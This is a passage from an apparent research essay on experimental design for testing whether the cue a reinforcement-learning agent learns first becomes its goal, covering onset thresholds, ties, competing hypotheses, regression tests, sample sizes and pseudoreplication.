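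| Choice | Proxy index of an agent that counts as capable | At least 0.8 for the proxy, at most 0.2 for the intended cue |

The same thresholds suit both bars because the researcher drew the bars in the same way. For unlike cues, such as a coin and a location, a 10-point steering effect might be easy to reach for one and hard for the other. A fairer threshold for each cue could be a fixed fraction of the effect it eventually reaches in runs where it is the only useful cue.

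Thresholds have to be low enough for both cues to cross them early, but a score can cross a low threshold by chance, producing a false onset. Suppose an agent guesses between two objects in 1,000 levels, and the threshold is 53% correct. It has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold at any one checkpoint and, if the errors are independent, about an 89% chance of crossing it at least once over 74 checkpoints. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row reduces the chance of a false onset to about 0.2%. The onset is then the first of the three checkpoints.

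A forecast also needs a deadline, such as 20% of the way through training, after which new measurements can't be used. Without one, a researcher could keep measuring until the agent had nearly settled on a goal and then report which feature it had learned first.

The results may still depend on the thresholds. The researcher can choose a lower and a higher set of thresholds in advance and report the order under all three sets. If the order of two cues reverses from one set to another, the run has no clear learning order.

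### Handling ties

Two onsets at the same checkpoint are a tie. Onsets at neighbouring checkpoints may also be a tie, because a slightly different set of test levels could have reversed their order. To check, the researcher can repeatedly draw random samples from the test results, recalculate both onsets each time, and count the run as a tie unless the same cue comes first in at least 95% of the samples. If only one cue has an onset by the deadline, that cue came first. If neither does, the run has no learning order and belongs in a separate category.

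How ties are counted can change the result considerably. Suppose 100 runs include 30 ties, and in 56 of the other 70 the agent adopts the cue it learned first. The success rate is 80% if ties are excluded, 86% if they count as successes, and 56% if they count as failures. Researchers should report the number of ties and should not use the adopted goal to break them.

Leaving out the ties also discards some of the most informative runs, those with closely matched cues, because ties will be most common there. It is better to resolve them where possible. If each checkpoint includes the state of the optimiser, the environment and the random-number generator, the researcher can rerun the short interval in which both onsets fell and save the network every few hundred steps.

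## Which results would confirm or refute the inference

The arguments about learning order rest on four hypotheses about what determines an agent's goal. Under persistence, the first rewarded feature that could serve as an objective becomes the goal and remains so. Under replacement, an early goal lasts only until training finds a policy that earns more reward, or one that earns the same reward and is simpler. Under shared cause, salience makes a network learn a feature early and separately makes the agent adopt it as its goal, so the order itself has no effect. Under chance, the goal depends on random differences between training runs, and neither salience nor order changes the odds. Real agents may well fit a mixture of these hypotheses, but the pure forms are useful because they predict different results in some experiments.

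### What each hypothesis predicts

| Manipulation | Persistence | Replacement | Shared cause | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary salience while the cues are perfectly correlated | Agents adopt the more salient cue | Agents adopt the more salient cue | Agents adopt the more salient cue | Goals do not follow salience |
| Reverse the order at fixed salience | The goal follows the order | The goal follows the order at first, but the effect fades with longer joint training | The more salient cue wins in either order | The mix of goals is the same in either order |
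| Add distinguishing levels and train for longer | Agents that learned the proxy first keep it | Agents switch to the intended objective, sooner if there are more such levels | Any switch depends on salience and predictivity, whichever cue came first | Switches follow no regular pattern |
| Repeat with many seeds | Goals differ only where the learning order differs | Final goals agree more than early goals do | Goals differ mainly where the cues are closely matched | Goals differ and are unrelated to order |

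Varying salience under perfect correlation is the easiest of these experiments, but it can't distinguish between persistence, replacement and shared cause. Suppose the two-bar maze has a long red bar and a short blue one. Under persistence, the network learns red first and the agent keeps it as its goal. Under replacement, the agent keeps red because no level rewards a switch and red is probably the simpler rule too. Under shared cause, the agent also adopts red, because red is salient.

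Suppose 47 of 50 agents adopt red, and each agent had a 95% chance of doing so under each of the three hypotheses, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The result favours each hypothesis over random choice by a factor of about 13 billion. It doesn't change the hypotheses' odds relative to one another, and neither would another thousand runs. Recording onset times wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses either, since all three also predict that the network learns red first.

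Reversing the order separates persistence from shared cause. It is best to do this both with two equally salient cues and with one cue moderately more salient, because when the cues are equal, shared cause and chance both predict an even split in either order. Brown and Young found part of the pattern that persistence predicts. When the two training objects shared a feature, their agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second object than if it belonged to the first. However, this was not a reversal of two cues that both accompany reward throughout.

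Levels that distinguish the two goals can show whether an agent keeps its early goal or replaces it, but a switch is evidence only against the broad claim that early goals persist. The narrower claim, that an early goal persists when the cues are perfectly correlated, is consistent with agents in the dish game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues eventually ceasing to pursue the proxy.

Repeated seeds test the chance hypothesis, though an outcome that looks random may have a cause that nobody has measured. A researcher can seed the starting weights and the level sequence separately and train agents on every combination of, say, ten of each. If agents with the same starting weights mostly adopt the same goal, something in the untrained network, possibly salience, influences the outcome. Some runs should also be exact repeats, because parallel computation on graphics processors can make results vary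 even with the same seed (Krishnamachari, 2026, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*).

### Confirming the correlational claim

The correlational claim needs to be tested against the match rate expected by chance, which is often well above 50%. Suppose the network learns red first in 90% of runs and the agent adopts red as its goal in 90%, but the two are unrelated. The first-learned cue and the goal will still match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of runs, so that match rate would be no evidence for the claim in that environment.

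If we add an equal number of runs from a second environment, where blue has the same advantage that red had, each colour is learned first in half of all the runs and becomes the goal in half. The baseline therefore falls to 50%, while the match rate stays at 82%. The correlational claim is now true across the two environments but false within each of them, because the whole correlation comes from the difference in salience between environments. Researchers therefore have to say which set of runs the claim covers.

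A match rate clearly above the right baseline would confirm the claim for that set of runs. To refute it, a researcher needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any advantage worth having, such as 10 percentage points over the baseline. A result that fails to reach statistical significance is not enough, because a small experiment can easily produce one.

### Testing prediction beyond salience

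The predictive claim calls for a regression with one row for each training run. The outcome is 1 if the agent adopted the proxy and 0 if it adopted the intended objective:

log-odds of adopting the proxy = β₀ + β₁S + β₂P + β₃T.

S is the proxy's advantage in salience, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the intended cue's onset time to the proxy's in single-cue runs. P is the proxy's predictivity minus the intended cue's, so it is zero when the cues are perfectly correlated. T is the same log ratio as S, but uses onset times from the combined run whose outcome the researcher wants to predict. For example, suppose red is the proxy and blue is the intended cue. If red takes 200,000 steps to learn alone and blue takes 400,000, S is ln 2, or 0.69. If red then reaches its onset at 250,000 steps in a combined run and blue at 750,000, T is ln 3, or 1.10.

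The test is whether including T improves predictions for cue pairs that were not used to fit the model. The researcher fits the regression with and without T on most of the pairs, then uses each version to forecast the goals of agents trained on the rest. A suitable score is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the goal the agent adopted. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 1.61 if it was 20%.

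The researcher must keep all runs on the same cue pair together when dividing the data into fitting and test sets. Runs on the same pair resemble one another, so if some were used to fit the model and others to test it, the model could do well just from which pair each run used. Krishnamachari recommends grouped splits for this reason. A stricter test leaves out every pair that contains a particular cue, which is seven of the 28 pairs when there are eight cues. The nine combinations of bar lengths in the maze would be too few and too alike for this test, so it also needs other kinds of cue, such as brightness or location.

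Onset times count only if they fall before the forecast deadline. If only one cue's onset does, the researcher can set the other's onset to the deadline. Agents with mixed goals don't fit a yes-or-no outcome, and leaving them out could distort the result, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with the proxy index as the outcome.

Order adds to salience if T reduces the log loss on unseen pairs and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies above zero. It adds nothing useful if the whole interval lies below the smallest reduction worth having, which the researcher sets in advance. An interval that covers both possibilities leaves the matter open. The claim that order predicts the goal better than salience does requires one more comparison, between a model with only T and one with only S. (Both can include P.)

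Similarly, Brown and Young compared models with and without stage order. On training histories left out of the fit, the average error was 0.153 with order and 0.155 without, each with a standard error of about 0.003. Both models were tested on the same agents, so their errors probably rose and fell together. Judging whether the improvement is real therefore requires the standard error of the difference rather than the two separate standard errors.

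The possible gain was also limited, because no model that adds up feature values could have had an error below 0.125 on the full data. Using the order closed about 7% of the gap between the order-blind model's error and that limit. However, the order used was that of training stages, not of onset times within a stage.

### Why adjusting for salience does not establish causation

Shared cause could still explain a positive result from the regression. S is an average for a pair of cues, whereas T comes from the individual run. If red happens to be unusually salient to one network, this will affect T but not S. The researcher can partly correct for this by using copies of each untrained network for single-cue runs, which takes about three times as much compute, but the resulting measure of salience will still contain error.

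Even a modest error in measuring salience can make the learning order appear to affect the goal. In the earlier example, the true difference in salience alone determined the goal, and onset times measured that difference more accurately than a test before training did. Suppose the difference and the errors in both measurements follow normal distributions centred on zero, and a researcher looks only at runs in which the two cues scored as equally salient on the test. The first-learned feature would still become the goal in about 80% of these runs, although the order has no effect. This happens because the cues still differ in salience, and the onset times reflect differences that the test missed.

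More data make the mistake more likely, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a coefficient without removing the bias from measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied claims in social science that one measure predicts an outcome over and above another. They found that false positives were most common when samples were large and the measures were moderately reliable, with rates approaching 100% in some cases.

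Salience is also only one possible shared cause. Early in training, an agent might happen to find the reward several times while responding to the red bar. This could make the onset of red earlier and also push the policy towards red, and we could not have predicted it by measuring the untrained network.

### Confirming or refuting the causal claim

Randomly assigning the order avoids these problems. The causal claim would be confirmed for a given environment if agents that practised with one colour early adopted it as their goal more often than agents that had the same practice spread through training. The difference would have to persist after identical final training, and it should appear whichever colour comes early.

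A partial effect would show that order is a cause of the goal an agent adopts, but would contradict the simple rule that the first-learned feature becomes the goal. For example, if early practice raised adoption of a colour from 50% to 75%, a designer who taught the intended cue first would still fail to get the intended goal in a quarter of agents.

Refuting the causal claim takes many more runs than confirming it. Krishnamachari's procedure for claims of "no difference" is to choose a margin before the experiment and check that the whole 95% confidence interval falls inside it. If the margin is 10 percentage points either way, the order has no effect, and half of the agents in each group adopt the colour, the experiment needs about 526 runs per group for an 80% chance of passing this check. At 40 minutes a run, both groups together take about 700 hours on a graphics processor. Even then,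 the result refutes the claim only for the lengths of head start tested, since a longer one might have had an effect.

If the correlational claim failed, that would not by itself refute the causal one. Learning a cue early could make an agent more likely to adopt it, while another influence in ordinary training worked against this effect and hid it.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference between 75% adoption in the early group and 50% in the spread group. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for clinical studies, give a formula for comparing two proportions. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, the number of runs in each group is

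n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. Here p̄ is 0.625, and

n = (1.342 + 0.557)² / 0.0625 = 57.7.

The experiment therefore needs 58 independently seeded runs in each group, which would take about 77 hours of computing for both groups. A more cautious calculation, using the continuity correction described in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, raises the requirement to 66 runs per group.

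The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Distinguishing 90% from 50% takes 20 runs per group, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes 388. The calculation also assumes a single planned comparison. A researcher who makes five comparisons and divides the 5% significance level equally among them needs 87 runs per group to detect the original difference with the same power.

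Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The two runs in each pair, one from each group, would start from the same weights and use the same levels as far as possible. If early practice only moves agents towards the colour practised early, 29 pairs would be enough. If these shared conditions do not make the two runs more alike, pairing will not reduce the number of runs needed.

Extra test levels can't make up for too few runs. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, define the experimental unit as the smallest thing that a researcher can independently assign to a treatment. Here that is the training run, because every test level for an agent shares the same training history. Observations from one unit tend to be alike, and the sample has to grow by a factor of

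1 + (m − 1) × ICC

to compensate. In this formula m is the number of observations per unit, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are.

Suppose half of the agents prefer red and half prefer blue, and each chooses its preferred colour in 98% of test levels. The intraclass correlation is then about 0.92. Testing 58 agents on 1,000 levels each produces 58,000 choices, but these carry only about as much information about the training procedure as 63 independent choices. Ten agents tested on a million levels each would provide about as much information as 11. The researcher needs enough levels to classify each agent reliably, but more than that add almost no information.

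Treating the levels as independent can produce a strong result when there is no real difference. If two groups of five such agents are trained in exactly the same way, the groups will contain different numbers of red-preferring agents about three quarters of the time. A test that counts 5,000 choices per group will then find an overwhelming difference. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats measured ten times each. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gave a p-value of 0.00000027, while the correct analysis gave 0.287.

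Too few seeds can mislead even without this error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents on a simulated running task with identical settings but different seeds, then split them into two sets of five. The sets' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher will accept, and warns that the usual tests can misstate those rates when the data violate the tests' assumptions.

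### Results that decide nothing

Incapable agents provide no evidence about goals. One of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line did worse than a random agent when both lines in the test were pure red, green or blue, so its choices there are weak evidence of what it was pursuing. But dropping such agents can bias a comparison. Suppose 6 of 58 agents in each group are incapable, and among the rest 39 in the early group and 26 in the spread group adopt the colour in question. The difference among capable agents is 25 percentage points. If all the incapable agents in the spread group would have adopted the colour and none in the early group would have, the difference across all agents would be only 12 points. In the opposite case it would be 33. If the conclusion changes within this range, the experiment is inconclusive. A researcher who needs 58 capable agents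 per group and expects 10% to be incapable should train 65 per group.

If two features have the same onset time in a run, neither counts as learned first, so the run can't count for or against the claim that learning order correlates with or predicts the agent's goal. In a randomised experiment, the run still belongs in the comparison, grouped by the order the researcher assigned to it.

An order manipulation can fail because the network did not learn the early colour before the other one appeared. Finding no effect on the goal would then not show whether order matters. Partial failure also weakens the test. If the head start fails in 20% of the early group, and those agents behave like the spread group, the early group's expected rate falls from 75% to 70% and the experiment needs 93 runs per group. The failed runs should stay in the main analysis, because the starting weights that made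 the manipulation fail may also favour a particular goal. Hickey and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a trial of heart surgery, in which 16.4% of the patients assigned to one operation did not receive it.

Some preferences depend on the form of the test. The maze agents, for example, can appear to prefer colour when the line they are offered is red and shape when it is green. The verdict should therefore rest on several forms of test that were chosen in advance and agree with one another. Small inconsistencies are likely when there are many agents and tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which they attributed to statistical noise.

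### Why a verdict must name the training length and the correlation

The same agents can appear to keep their early goals or replace them, depending on when in training they are tested. In the earlier example based on the theory of Elliott and colleagues, a better policy replaced a simple one with an extra regret of 0.02 at about 54,500 trajectories. A researcher who stopped at 40,000 would conclude that early goals persist, while one who stopped at 80,000 would conclude that later goals replace them. If the cues were perfectly correlated, the switch would never happen.

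An experiment in which no levels distinguish between the goals can't show what would happen if 0.1% of them did, and an early goal that lasts for 200 million steps may not last for a billion. A usable conclusion would be as specific as this hypothetical one: in two-bar mazes with conflicts in 0.1% of levels, 75% of agents given early practice with red still preferred it after 10 million steps, compared with 50% of agents whose practice with red was spread out.

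Testing saved checkpoints shows how the result changes with training length and takes little extra compute. But many training runs gradually reduce the learning rate to zero, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run is not equivalent to the end of a run half as long. The researcher therefore has to keep the learning rate constant or do separate runs of different lengths. Each degree of correlation needs its own runs in either case. With four shares of distinguishing levels, and two groups of 58 runs for each share, the experiment would take 464 runs, or about 310 hours on a graphics processor.
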